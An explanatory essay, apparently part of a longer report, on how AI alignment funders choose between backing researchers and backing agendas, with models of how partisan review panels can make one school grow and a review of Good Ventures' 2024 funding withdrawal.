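When a founder pitches an idea that isn't on Coefficient's list, the grantmakers have to judge the founder as much as the idea. Some funders judge mainly the person. They reason that nobody can rank agent theory against interpretability, but people can recognise an able researcher, so a funder should pay able researchers and let them choose the agenda.

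The argument for backing researchers instead of judging their agendas has three premises: people outside a researcher's school can tell that the researcher is good, good researchers abandon agendas that aren't working, and freedom improves their work. The third premise has the best evidence.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether this kind of freedom usually leads to good research.

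They studied 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research, appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995. The institute says it funds "people, not projects". Most of these investigators got five years of funding and a mild first review, and those the institute dropped got two more years to wind down. The comparison group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended on outside grants, especially from the NIH. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project.

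Because the scientists were not randomly assigned to the two groups, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators in earlier papers, funding and career stage, and compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that an appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

The investigators also published 35% more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier research, since a programme that merely picked stars should not produce more failures. But the number of papers rose by about as much, so the share of flops may hardly have changed.

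Nintil, a blog about how science is organised, doubts that the appointments caused the whole gain. Before their appointments, the investigators already had more than twice as many top-1% papers as the prize winners, on average. The institute's jury also studied each finalist closely, so it may have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show. A simpler method in the same paper gives a gain of just under 44% in top papers. Azoulay and colleagues prefer the larger figure because the simpler method ignores the groups' initial differences. The true effect is probably positive, but its size is very uncertain.

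The investigators also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH's researchers. Nintil found a similar pattern in an evaluation of the Pioneer Award, the NIH's own scheme for backing people, which pays about $700,000 a year for five years. Experts rated the winners' papers well above those of similar NIH grantees, but the same money spread over ordinary grants would have produced about twice as many papers. The award's freedom also mattered less to unsuccessful applicants than one might expect, since 80% of them pursued their idea at least partly anyway.

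This evidence applies only partly to alignment. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute looked for nominees who had published a high-impact paper without their former supervisor, and senior biologists could agree on which papers those were. They could also agree on whether the freedom had produced good results. Within four years Capecchi had strong evidence that his method worked, and the NIH's reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored them. An agent theorist with the same freedom has no comparable way to convince an interpretability researcher that the work succeeded.

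The study therefore supports giving able people freedom in a field whose members can recognise success, but it offers little evidence on how to choose between schools of thought. The slow results are also awkward for alignment funders. The two groups' output diverged only four to five years after the appointments, so a funder that checked after a year or two would have seen no benefit.

### Schemes that back people in alignment

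Funders choose researchers earliest through doctoral fellowships. Open Philanthropy ran one for AI students, and the Future of Life Institute runs one named after Vitalik Buterin. Both were designed to support a student through several years of study instead of a single project. The student may still be choosing an agenda, but needs a supervisor, and far more departments can supervise machine learning than agent theory.

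General support, which is money not tied to one project, gives an organisation similar freedom. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI were of this kind.

The Long-Term Future Fund was for years the main source of small grants to individuals. Lightspeed Grants, a fast grant programme that Habryka's organisation ran in 2023, listed some grants by that fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as models. One was $82,000 for Robert Miles to spend a year making videos and podcasts about alignment and helping newcomers enter the field. Another was $23,544 for Daniel Filan to make 12 more podcast episodes. These one-line descriptions include the amount and purpose, but not why the fund trusted this person more than another. Habryka, who had made grants for both funds, said the Long-Term Future Fund was explaining fewer of its grants in writing, which left donors with little insight into its choices.

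A regrantor gets a budget from a funder and can make grants on their own judgement. Manifund (2025) compares the job to investing in startups, where the standard advice is to look at the founders more than the idea, and tells its regrantors to "fund people, not projects". It asks them to spend at least five hours a month on regranting. Several of its 2025 regrantors had received Manifund grants themselves.

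The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants work in a similar way. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks the Speculators who approve these grants. On Lightcone Commons, funders can also invite "direct grantors" to pay projects immediately. This table gives the current terms, with Lightspeed Grants for comparison.

| Scheme | Who decides | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund regranting | 13 regrantors in 2025, each alone | $2 million in 2025, mostly in grants of $5,000 to $50,000 | Can pay within a week |
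| Speculation grants | About 40 Speculators | $400,000 to $500,000 each, about $20 million in all | Usually paid within a month of approval; individuals need a charity to receive the money for them |
| Lightcone Commons direct grants | Grantors invited by a funder | Budget set by the funder | Paid at once; the next round's first money for the project repays the grantor |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Fund managers | $1.2 million in 2025 | Closing; its last $2.8 million or so goes mainly through Lightcone Commons |
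| Lightspeed Grants (2023) | About five evaluators | $5 million round, for requests of $5,000 to $5 million | Reply within 14 days to urgent requests |

The organizations that support individuals are changing. The Long-Term Future Fund announced its closure in August 2026, and in September Coefficient moved its grants for people entering the field to BlueDot Impact, according to Manifund.

Manifund has started to judge its early grants in hindsight. In 2023 a regrantor and Chen gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which was then a plan for a game. Its founder dropped the game and built interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use. The grant is a good example of what backing a person can do, since a reviewer scoring the original plan would not have been assessing those tools.

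Another grant, of $143,000, started the research group Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. *Regranting in 2026* values that stake at $7.6 million, more than all of Manifund's regranting until then. The valuation comes from the $160 million that Coefficient gave Resolution, so it shows that the regrantors spotted early what a larger funder would later like, which is a useful skill, but not that the research made AI safer. The successes are also selected from a larger set of grants. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total.

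### Can an outsider see who is able?

Weaver led the Rockefeller Foundation's work in the natural sciences for over 20 years. In advice for new staff that Nintil quotes, he warned that written references are neither very critical nor very frank. He told staff to spend years building close relationships with many shrewd scientists and to keep asking them about young researchers. He also told them to consider personal qualities, and described a man who was almost surely the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees. The man didn't wash, swore so violently that most people refused to work with him, and had no students or job.

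In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. According to Manifund, the fund said it did so because of public statements by him that it considered objectionable and contrary to its values. A funder may have good reasons to care about such statements, but it is then judging more than research ability.

Alignment funders openly depend on personal networks. Lightspeed Grants chose evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants and their references. Manifund (2026) looks for regrantors with "taste, dealflow, and hustle", where dealflow means the promising opportunities a person hears about.

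Through networks, funders can find people who would never answer a published call. But researchers mostly know others in their own school, and they more easily see talent in people who use their vocabulary. Manifund tries to correct for this by choosing regrantors with different specialities. In 2025 it gave evaluations, interpretability, policy and field-building as examples, but not theory. A funder who relies on networks can end up favouring a school without ever comparing schools.

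One funder's endorsement can also lead others to give. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger funded Timaeus first, and Manifund says that two other regrantors, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, added money because of his grant and endorsement. Public comments by Hubinger and Kidd then probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A later funder would see several separate supporters, though much of their confidence came from Hubinger.

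### Two applicants

Suppose two people each ask a grantmaker for a year's salary. One has just finished a degree in machine learning and has two conference papers, public code and a reference from a supervisor the grantmaker has met. The other taught herself agent theory. She has no publications, but she has written a long manuscript and has a reference from a theorist the grantmaker has never heard of.

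Suppose one in ten machine-learning graduates who apply is excellent, and so is one in ten theorists. Among the graduates, 80% of the excellent applicants and 20% of the rest have a record as good as this one. This graduate's chance of being excellent is then 31%. The grantmaker can't learn anything from the theorist's record, so the theorist's chance stays at 10%.

If the funder backs anyone above 25%, it will fund the graduate and reject the theorist. It will do the same with every similar pair, even though it believes theorists are excellent just as often and has no opinion about theory. The Howard Hughes jury would also have rejected the theorist, since she has no high-impact paper.

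A good reference could change the result. If the funder trusts a theorist who would praise 60% of excellent applicants and 10% of the others, that theorist's praise would raise her chance of being excellent to 40%, above the graduate's. But the funder has to decide which theorist to trust, and it can't easily check a theorist's past recommendations, because the schools disagree about which theorists have succeeded. Choosing a referee therefore requires part of the comparison the funder hoped to avoid.

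The funder could also pay for a trial. A regrantor could send a researcher $25,000 within days, while a speculation grant would require her to find a charity to receive the money. Ten such trials would cost $250,000 and include one excellent theorist on average. A few months are enough to see whether someone finishes what they start, finds their own mistakes and answers objections well. Those qualities matter in any school of thought, and an outsider can partly judge them. A trial won't show whether she is working on the right problem.

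### Do able researchers leave bad agendas?

If every agenda has a 20% chance of proving useful, a researcher tied to one agenda succeeds 20% of the time. If she can switch once, and she drops a useless agenda half the time but never drops a useful one, her chance of success rises to 28%. But if she can't tell them apart and drops either kind half the time, it stays at 20%. Letting researchers change course therefore helps only to the extent that they can notice when an agenda is failing.

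Interpretability researchers often get evidence that they should change direction, as Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders. Theory groups can change direction too, though MIRI took years to move from mathematics to policy.

Able people can also go on disagreeing for a long time. In a review of other researchers' proposals, Soares argued that the field was neglecting what he considers a central problem. He expects that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly extend to new kinds of tasks, but that the good behavior it learned in training will not. Either he has held on to a mistaken view, or many other able researchers have neglected an important problem. A funder that backs researchers on both sides for their talent may be hedging sensibly, but it can't count on that talent to bring them to agreement.

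Researchers also have practical reasons to stay in one school of thought. Their colleagues, reputation and references usually come from it, so leaving weakens their next grant application. A long grant reduces that pressure by giving them time to be beginners again.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

Soares also thinks some alignment research needs one person to work on it for years, and that a funder can't shorten that time by hiring more people. He gives Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry as examples of this kind of long individual work.

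Soares imagines that aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help. Forty researchers could finish the job in 25 years, and 4,000 could not finish it sooner. He uses the example to argue against research that advances both alignment and AI capabilities, because even if it helps alignment more than capabilities, it leaves less time for the slow pieces.

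The slow pieces would be cheap to fund. Four people at $200,000 a year cost $20 million over 25 years, less than Coefficient's three-year grant to BlueDot. But a series of one-year grants suits this work badly, because researchers have to show progress long before there is any. In one mathematical model of research funding, the best strategy is to start many projects and stop the unpromising ones early. Nintil objects that the model takes the supply of projects as given, whereas scientists won't propose slow, ambitious work unless they expect the money to last.

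More money could still help by paying for separate attempts. If each researcher has an independent 10% chance of completing a slow piece of work, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. The attempts would have to be different, so the funder should avoid choosing ten students of the same teacher.

Others doubt that theory can get far ahead of the technology. They see alignment as an advanced branch of AI research, some of which can't start until AI has progressed further, so a theorist who began 25 years early would spend much of that time waiting. AI assistants might also shorten the slow pieces, as Open Philanthropy hoped in its 2025 call. And a donor who expects AI research to be fully automated by 2035 would get little from a piece that takes until 2051. These replies don't fully refute Soares's argument, because the slow pieces might still take five years, if not 25.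 No one has measured how much of alignment theory consists of such pieces, and theorists are the people best placed to guess.

### When the choice of person is a choice of agenda

A funder who backs Vanessa Kosoy is backing her learning-theoretic agenda, even if the grant leaves her free to work on something else. The same is true of most established researchers. Funding the person changes the terms of the grant, but the funder still has to compare agendas and decide how much theoretical work to support.

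A student or recent graduate might take up any of several agendas. If the funder can't predict what they will be working on in two years, it really has left the choice to them. Backing people also makes more sense when plans go out of date quickly, as Neuronpedia's did, and when the grant is small. A careful review of a $10,000 request can easily cost more than the expected loss from funding it by mistake.

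Backing researchers without judging their agendas is a poor fit for large grants to established groups, because the sums justify a proper review and the group's agenda is usually known. Using regrantors doesn't remove the need to compare agendas, because whoever hands out the budgets must choose between regrantors from different schools of thought, much as donors on Lightcone Commons choose between evaluators.

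A funder that backs people can check whether it has favored one school of thought by recording each grantee's school when the grant starts, the school of whoever recommended them, and what they are working on two years later. If 18 of 20 grantees came from one school on the recommendation of its members, the funder has ranked the schools, whether or not it meant to. If those grantees have since spread out across different agendas, they were free to change direction.

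## How could funding choices make one school grow at another's expense?

When most of a funder's grantees come from one school, the imbalance can affect later grants, because current grantees often help choose future ones.

### From one grant to the next

A grant to an interpretability group pays researchers' salaries. The researchers supervise students, who learn interpretability methods and the group's sense of which problems are worth solving. Some of the students publish, find jobs and win grants. After a few years, funders ask them to review proposals, recommend applicants or advise on a list of topics. They tend to see the most promise in work they know, so their advice brings more money to interpretability, which pays for more students.

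Currie argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that training gives scientists tacit expectations about which questions and answers are legitimate. He also cites a model by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor in which students inherit their laboratory's habits. If cautious habits are easier to pass on than adventurous ones, cautious laboratories come to dominate.

Alignment already has people who have been on both the receiving and the granting side of funding, such as Manifund's grantees who became regrantors and the two MIRI leaders who served as Recommenders. This isn't improper, since a funder who wants informed judges has to choose from people the field has trained.

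The loop can also break if newcomers leave for companies or change schools, or if funders recruit judges from elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers are its own employees, so the field's makeup affects them only through whom Coefficient hires and consults. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science help determine how scientists divide themselves among methods. If so, funders can weaken the loop as well as strengthen it.

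### Two schools of equal merit

Suppose 60% of a field's researchers work on interpretability and 40% on theory, and the two schools are equally good. A funder makes many grants of equal size in each round. For each grant, judges choose between one interpretability proposal and one equally good theory proposal. The judges are a random sample of the field and always back their own school. By the next round, each school's share of researchers, and so of judges, matches its share of the money.

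Suppose 60% of the judges are interpretability researchers and every judge controls an equal budget, roughly as in the S-process. The interpretability researchers then control 60% of the money and spend it all on interpretability, so the shares stay at 60/40 indefinitely.

If five randomly chosen judges vote on each grant instead, the grant goes to interpretability whenever at least three of them are interpretability researchers. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 35%, the chance of four is 26%, and the chance of five is 8%, so interpretability gets about 68% of the grants. In the next round, 68% of the judges are interpretability researchers, and the same calculation gives interpretability 81% of the grants, then 95% in the round after that.

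The judges are no more biased than they were with separate budgets, but judges who are outvoted on a grant have no effect on who gets it. Larger panels increase the majority's advantage. With 11 judges, interpretability would win 75% of the grants in the first round, compared with an average of 60% if one randomly chosen judge decided each grant.

Real judges sometimes prefer the other school's proposal. This table shows interpretability's share of the money if judges back their own school 100%, 80% or 60% of the time.

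| Round | Separate budgets, always own school | Vote of five, always own school | Vote of five, own school 80% of the time | Vote of five, own school 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 68% | 61% | 54% |
| 2 | 60% | 81% | 62% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 95% | 64% | 51% |

A small lead grows only if judges back their own school more than about 77% of the time. When the schools are nearly equal, a vote of five judges multiplies a small lead among the votes by 15/8. But judges who sometimes vote for the other school shrink the lead before the votes are counted. If they back their own school 60% of the time, a school with 60% of the judges gets only 52% of the votes. Below 77%, they shrink the lead by more than the vote multiplies it, so the schools drift back towards equality. At 80%, interpretability's share rises slowly and settles at about 85%.

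However, even a faint preference can cause a large bias. If two proposals are equal, a judge who slightly prefers interpretability will vote for it every time unless something else affects the vote. In practice, proposals differ and judges misjudge them, and these differences and errors often outweigh a faint preference. Unreliable reviewing, like that of the cancer reviewers who disagreed so much, may therefore protect a small school.

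The speed also depends on how many researchers' jobs are at stake in each round. If only a fifth were, always-partisan panels would raise interpretability's share from 60% to about 62% in the first round and need almost nine rounds to reach 81%. At that pace, a funder has time to notice the trend, unless a small school has so few people that losing two of them would close it.

### Would researchers spread out by themselves?

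The loop would matter less if researchers had their own reasons to join a neglected school. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed how ambition could provide one. He imagined chemists choosing between two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it but levels off. In one version, a method used by n people has a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success, where p is the limit that chance approaches and k sets how quickly it gets there as people join. For simplicity, he assumed that at most one method can succeed.

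Suppose 100 chemists are choosing between two methods, with p at 60% for the better method and 30% for the other, and k at 0.1. If they all choose the better method, the community has a 60% chance of success. Under Kitcher's formula, the best split is about 53 to 47, which raises the chance to 89%. The inferior method is worth pursuing because the last 40 people add almost nothing to the better method's chance of success.

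If every chemist wanted to use the better method, the community would miss this gain. Kitcher then supposed that they all want a prize and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Under these assumptions, chemists will leave a crowded method for a less promising one with fewer rivals. In the example, about 67 end up on the better method and 33 on the other, and the community's chance of success is still 89%.

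Michael Strevens, another philosopher, extended this argument to the custom of giving nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, which he argued leads scientists to divide their labor efficiently. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this conclusion depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, because the same custom discourages scientists from checking each other's results.

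Kitcher's chemists also know each method's chances and can recognise a correct answer, whereas alignment researchers can't agree on the chances or on what counts as a correct answer. If a researcher's main reward is the next grant, and the funder's advisers mostly come from the larger school, leaving that school may reduce the researcher's chance of getting it.

Prize-seekers may also all stay on one method when the other needs a critical mass of people to have any real chance, because nobody gains by moving first. Kitcher's remedy was for laboratory directors to move whole teams at once. A funder can do the same by paying for a complete theory group instead of one theorist at a time.

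Kitcher gave a historical reason for keeping small schools alive. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that continents could not move, because the necessary forces were impossibly large. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thought science was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence at the time made it unreasonable.

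### Too little exploration

Kitcher's chemists gain by choosing a method that few others use, but researchers can also gain by letting others take the risks. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, simulated scientists who choose repeatedly between two options. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) describe a version with eight scientists in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* One option always yields 0. The other yields 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 9, so a single try has about a 46% chance of a loss.

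Each scientist usually takes whichever option has done better in their own experience and that of their contacts, and occasionally tries the other. Bad luck can make the better option look worse, since even its average over 50 tries is below zero about 22% of the time. Once everyone has abandoned the better option, only an occasional try of it can reveal the mistake.

Exploration helps everyone who sees the result, but only the explorer gives up a turn on the option that looked better. O'Connor (2017) describes this as a free-rider problem, in which scientists want to leave the risky work to others. Kummerfeld and Zollman concluded that in some situations, actively encouraging unpopular and risky research would improve science as a whole.

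This is a reason to fund theory even if most researchers wouldn't choose it, but the result holds only in some situations. When Rosenstock and colleagues made the better option more rewarding or less variable, how the scientists shared results mattered much less. It mattered most in small communities with little data and options that were hard to tell apart. Alignment may well fit that description, though nobody has shown that it does. Rosenstock and colleagues did not test the free-rider problem itself.

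### A funder that sees only familiar projects

In these models, scientists decide what to work on. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a central funder. Its simulation places possible research projects on a grid, where neighbouring squares are similar projects and a square's height is the value of its result. Grants last two to seven years. When researchers finish a project, they move to the best neighbouring square and compete for new money with newcomers who start at random squares.

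Avin compared several ways of choosing among them. Peer reviewers pick the most valuable proposals they can see, but they see only those within two squares of existing work. He based this limit on the experiment with anonymous medical proposals, where scores fell sharply once more than 70% of a proposal's key terms were new. A lottery picks proposals regardless of their value. Another method, which Avin called triage, splits the money equally between peer review and a lottery among proposals the reviewers can't see.

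He ran each simulation for 50 years. On grids of 10,000 squares or more, the lottery produced more valuable results than peer review, because reviewers kept funding work near what they knew while the lottery reached distant hills. Peer review did better when reviewers could see farther, but triage still outperformed it even when they could see four or five squares away.

Avin's reviewers have no loyalty to any school, but they neglect work that is unlike anything already done. Because they neglect it, nobody does it, and it stays unfamiliar. A funder could therefore create this feedback loop even if its judges were perfectly fair. Open Philanthropy's high bar for topics its staff did not know well is a mild version of this.

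The simulation may also overstate how well a lottery would work in practice. Avin gives all the researchers equal ability, so a lottery never passes over a brilliant one, and he says the results don't extend to funders who back people instead of projects. No project in the simulation does harm. Completed work reduces the value of nearby projects, which favours newcomers who start far away. Each result is an average of only five runs, and Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealised model.

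### Funding by lottery

Some funders already use lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council began its Explorer Grants in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation changed how it selects projects for its "Experiment!" scheme in 2017. Both schemes aim to encourage novel ideas and choose partly at random, according to *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018). The British Academy has introduced a lottery among applications that its reviewers judge to be of similar quality, according to the BMJ's *Funding by lottery . . . and other stories* (2022).

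In the two-school field, a lottery among all applications would stop the larger school's lead from growing. If 60% of applications came from interpretability, it would win about 60% of the grants in every round. The lottery would not help theory catch up, and the worst applications would be as likely to win as the best.

Most proposals for lotteries therefore begin with a review that removes weak applications. *Funding Research Randomly* (2026) compares this approach with ordinary peer review and a pure lottery, and finds trade-offs between choosing the best work, keeping costs down, and being impartial and fair. The review can also bring the loop back, because if five judges vote on which applications enter the lottery, the majority school can keep the other out before the draw. *Peer Review, Innovation, and Predicting the Future of Science* (2022) similarly argues that supporters of lotteries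 trust peer review too much and so limit how widely lotteries could be used.

An alignment funder could ask a theorist to screen theory applications for competence, ask people from other schools to check them for possible harm, and draw lots among those that pass. This suits a pool of $50,000 grants, but a funder making a grant as large as Resolution's $160 million has good reason to investigate and choose the recipient itself.

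### Does research on existential risk need more variety?

Currie applies these ideas to research on existential risk, including risks from AI. He contrasts "cold" searches, which work through possibilities close to what scientists already know, with "hot" ones, which jump to distant possibilities. He thinks modern science encourages cold searches because researchers depend on their peers' approval, a few central funders prefer safe projects, and a reputation for odd ideas can damage a career. He cites a *Nature* editorial saying that only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students will get a permanent university job, which leaves few able to risk research that is unlikely to succeed.

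Currie thinks existential risks call for hot searches because the events have no precedent, involve many interacting systems, and may come from sources nobody has thought of. He calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives suit the problem it faces. By that standard, incentives that work for cancer research could be wrong for alignment.

He also points out that even a community of cautious members can explore widely if they start far apart. A funder could therefore get variety by supporting several stubborn schools, without having to find unusually adventurous people.

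Currie's argument is informal, and he calls his list of causes speculative. It also fits alignment philanthropy less well than ordinary academic science. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI millions of dollars after most academic reviewers were unimpressed, which a cautious peer-review panel would have been very unlikely to do. The concentration of funding among a few funders fits alignment philanthropy better. Currie and Avin were colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between strangers would be.

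### When a school has earned its growth

A school may also grow because its research works. If interpretability tools began to catch deception that other methods missed, a good funder would give interpretability more money, newcomers would join it, and more judges would come from it. This would be the same feedback loop, but the result would be an improvement. Even Kitcher's community, which gains from variety, should move people towards a method whose prospects improve.

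Growth figures alone can't show whether a school grew because its proposals were better or because the panels were partisan. If interpretability had the better proposal 81% of the time, and impartial judges always chose the better one, it would win 81% of the grants. Under the partisan panels, it reached the same share in two rounds even though the schools had equal merit.

A funder could tell the difference by sending the same pairs of proposals to two panels, one with three interpretability researchers and two theorists, the other with those numbers reversed. Impartial judges would choose interpretability about equally often on both panels. If the proposals were equally good and judges backed their own school 80% of the time, interpretability would win about 65% of the grants on the panel where it had a majority and 35% on the other. With 100 pairs, a gap that large would very rarely occur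 by chance.

A gap would show that the field's makeup affects who gets money, but not that interpretability deserves less. Reviewers close to a subject may both favour it and understand it better, as Li found at the NIH. The funder would still need a test that both schools accepted in advance, such as whether interpretability tools can find a deception planted in a model. If interpretability passes such tests and panels with a majority of theorists also start funding it, its growth is probably deserved. If its share of the money rises only as its share of the reviewers does, and the agreed tests show no progress, the loop is the more likely explanation.

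## What does the record show about funding and the growth of schools?

Outsiders can't observe a funder's panels, so they have to judge from counts of researchers and papers, and from the few times a large funder suddenly arrived or left.

The fullest counts come from Arb Research. For 2025, its reviewers went through every alignment preprint they could find, every post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for specialists) and a year of Twitter. They sorted the results into agendas and, for most agendas, estimated the number of people working on them full time. This table totals the entries for each family of agendas, leaving out entries on individual companies. The staff column adds up the lowest figure from each estimate.

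| Family of agendas | Outputs listed | Share of outputs | Staff, low estimate | Agendas with no staff estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping and controlling behaviour | 222 | 29% | 311 | 9 of 25 |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% | 384 | 0 of 14 |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% | 361 | 0 of 12 |
| Theory | 65 | 8% | 14 | 1 of 9 |
| All others | 100 | 13% | 72 | 1 of 14 |

The first row leaves out the company teams that train models to behave, which would add more than 500 people.

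Output and staff counts give very different pictures of theory's relative size. Interpretability has three times as many outputs as theory but 27 times as many staff, and still 13 times as many on the highest estimates. Some interpretability staff are counted twice, since two of its agendas have the same estimate and the same list of names. The reviewers also used only public information and admit that they mostly caught work already clear enough to write a paper about, which probably undercounts early-stage theory. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, paid for the review, so the main evidence on how the field is divided comes from one of its grantees.

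These are also figures for a single year. Arb Research has published three yearly reviews, but it groups agendas by whatever people happen to be doing, so an agenda that appears for the first time may be new or may only have a new name. The most reliable sign of growth is the size of agendas that hardly existed in 2022. There are at least three:

- AI control, the approach that Redwood Research works on, has 22 outputs.
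- Chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, has 17.
- Emergent misalignment, the study of why training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, also has 17.

Together they have 56 outputs, almost as many as all nine theory agendas. The field has grown most in work on existing language models.

### Money, models and results

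Philanthropy is only one possible cause of that growth. AI companies hired heavily. Arb Research lists the funders of five of the behavioural agendas only as most of the industry or the big companies, and those of sparse coding as roughly everyone. When Coefficient and the companies fund the same work, outsiders cannot separate the effects of their funding.

Better models also made new kinds of research possible. Nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning until models reasoned at length in words, and control experiments need a model capable enough to attempt sabotage. Theorists gained much less from each new model because their work doesn't depend on having one. The field would therefore have shifted towards experiments even if every funder had been neutral.

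Research on emergent misalignment grew with the help of both funding and a surprising result that anyone with a model could check. Truthful AI, a nonprofit that Coefficient supports, found the effect, and other groups could repeat the experiment cheaply. Researchers at several organisations, including OpenAI, soon joined in. Arb Research puts Coefficient's support for this agenda at over $1 million, a small sum in this field. Agent theory has rarely offered newcomers surprising results that they could check themselves.

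At least four funders have supported the learning-theoretic agenda, including Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and two British government bodies, yet only three people work on it full time. Refusals by funders therefore do not fully explain why the theory school is small. Either the grants were small or few people are able and willing to do the work. If too few people are, more money would not have made the school much bigger by 2025, though money for students in 2018 might have.

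### Good Ventures leaves several areas

The best test of what funding does comes when a funder leaves for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, came close to providing such a test in June 2024.

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area, and would no longer add new causes by default. The foundation said that it had stretched itself too thin, that it had made the decision rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was probably leaving good opportunities unfunded. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that Good Ventures has no staff, so every new area took up the founding couple's own time.

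Forbes India reports that the couple gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. A 5 per cent cut would be about $30 million, nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in the same year.

Neither organisation published a list of the areas. Alexander Berger gave one example when he announced the change in *An update from Good Ventures*. His staff had wanted to explore research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. A commenter listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said the policy worked more like a blacklist of particular methods, associations and conclusions than like a cut to low priorities. Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, could no longer get grants even though it worked on AI safety.

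Moskovitz first said that the foundation was just reducing the number of things it had to answer for. He then agreed that it had made the cuts in "broad strokes". He had tried to judge grants one at a time, but couldn't predict which ones he would later regret, and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to defer to it. He cut the areas where he had little conviction and expected the most trouble. Critics thought the trouble was bad publicity, but he called that too narrow and also listed energy, attention, stress and political influence.

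So the foundation compared areas partly by the nonfinancial burden they placed on its owners, which can be reasonable. If one grant does twice as much good per dollar as another but takes ten times as much of the donor's attention, a donor short on attention but not money should prefer the other. But a funder's staff can't measure a donor's stress and a theorem on the same scale, and applicants can't know in advance how much stress they will cause.

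### What happened to the groups

*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* collected answers from the groups a few months later.

| Group | What it lost | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | Support for work on wild animals | The Navigation Fund, another foundation, through 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | Its largest funder, at 80% to 90% of its money | The Navigation Fund, until at least the end of 2026 |
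| Rethink Priorities | Support for invertebrate and wild animal research, and by its own estimate much of its potential funding for digital sentience | The Navigation Fund for insects only; some short-term money for digital sentience |
| Scientists studying insect sentience | Grants from Good Ventures | Only partly replaced |
| Leaf, a programme for teenagers | Open Philanthropy's grants for outreach to minors | Nobody, at the time |
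| Lightcone Infrastructure | Open Philanthropy grants | Other donors; it now runs Lightcone Commons |

The groups that recovered did so mostly because one other rich foundation already cared about animals, but it promised support for only a year or two. Responding was voluntary, and groups that had closed were unlikely to reply.

The episode is weak evidence about schools of alignment research. Most of the groups worked on animals, and Moskovitz said he was concentrating his attention on AI safety. No major technical agenda seems to have lost its main funder, so the withdrawal can't show what would happen to interpretability or agent theory if either did. It may have affected theory indirectly, since many theorists publish on LessWrong, but Lightcone, which runs the site, survived.

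The break was also short. In October 2025, about 16 months later, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, some right-of-centre AI policy work and some smaller areas, such as research on the long-term future. In 2026 Moskovitz became one of the biggest donors on Habryka's new platform, and *Lightcone Commons* listed $10 million from him over the first year if the first round went well.

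### Correcting beliefs about Open Philanthropy

The withdrawal led to claims that Open Philanthropy would not fund anything on the political right or anyone who criticised AI companies. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, responded to several of these claims.

He confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some right-of-centre policy advocacy, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy. His team recommended such projects to other donors instead. He said that millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available, but that years of searching had turned up few projects good enough to recommend. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy mostly didn't meet the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Both could be right, since a funder with a reputation for rejecting a kind of project will see few good examples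 of it.

Muehlhauser also circulated examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. Habryka checked the list and found that it included journalists whom Open Philanthropy had never funded. Muehlhauser's colleague had made the mistake, but most of the list was accurate.

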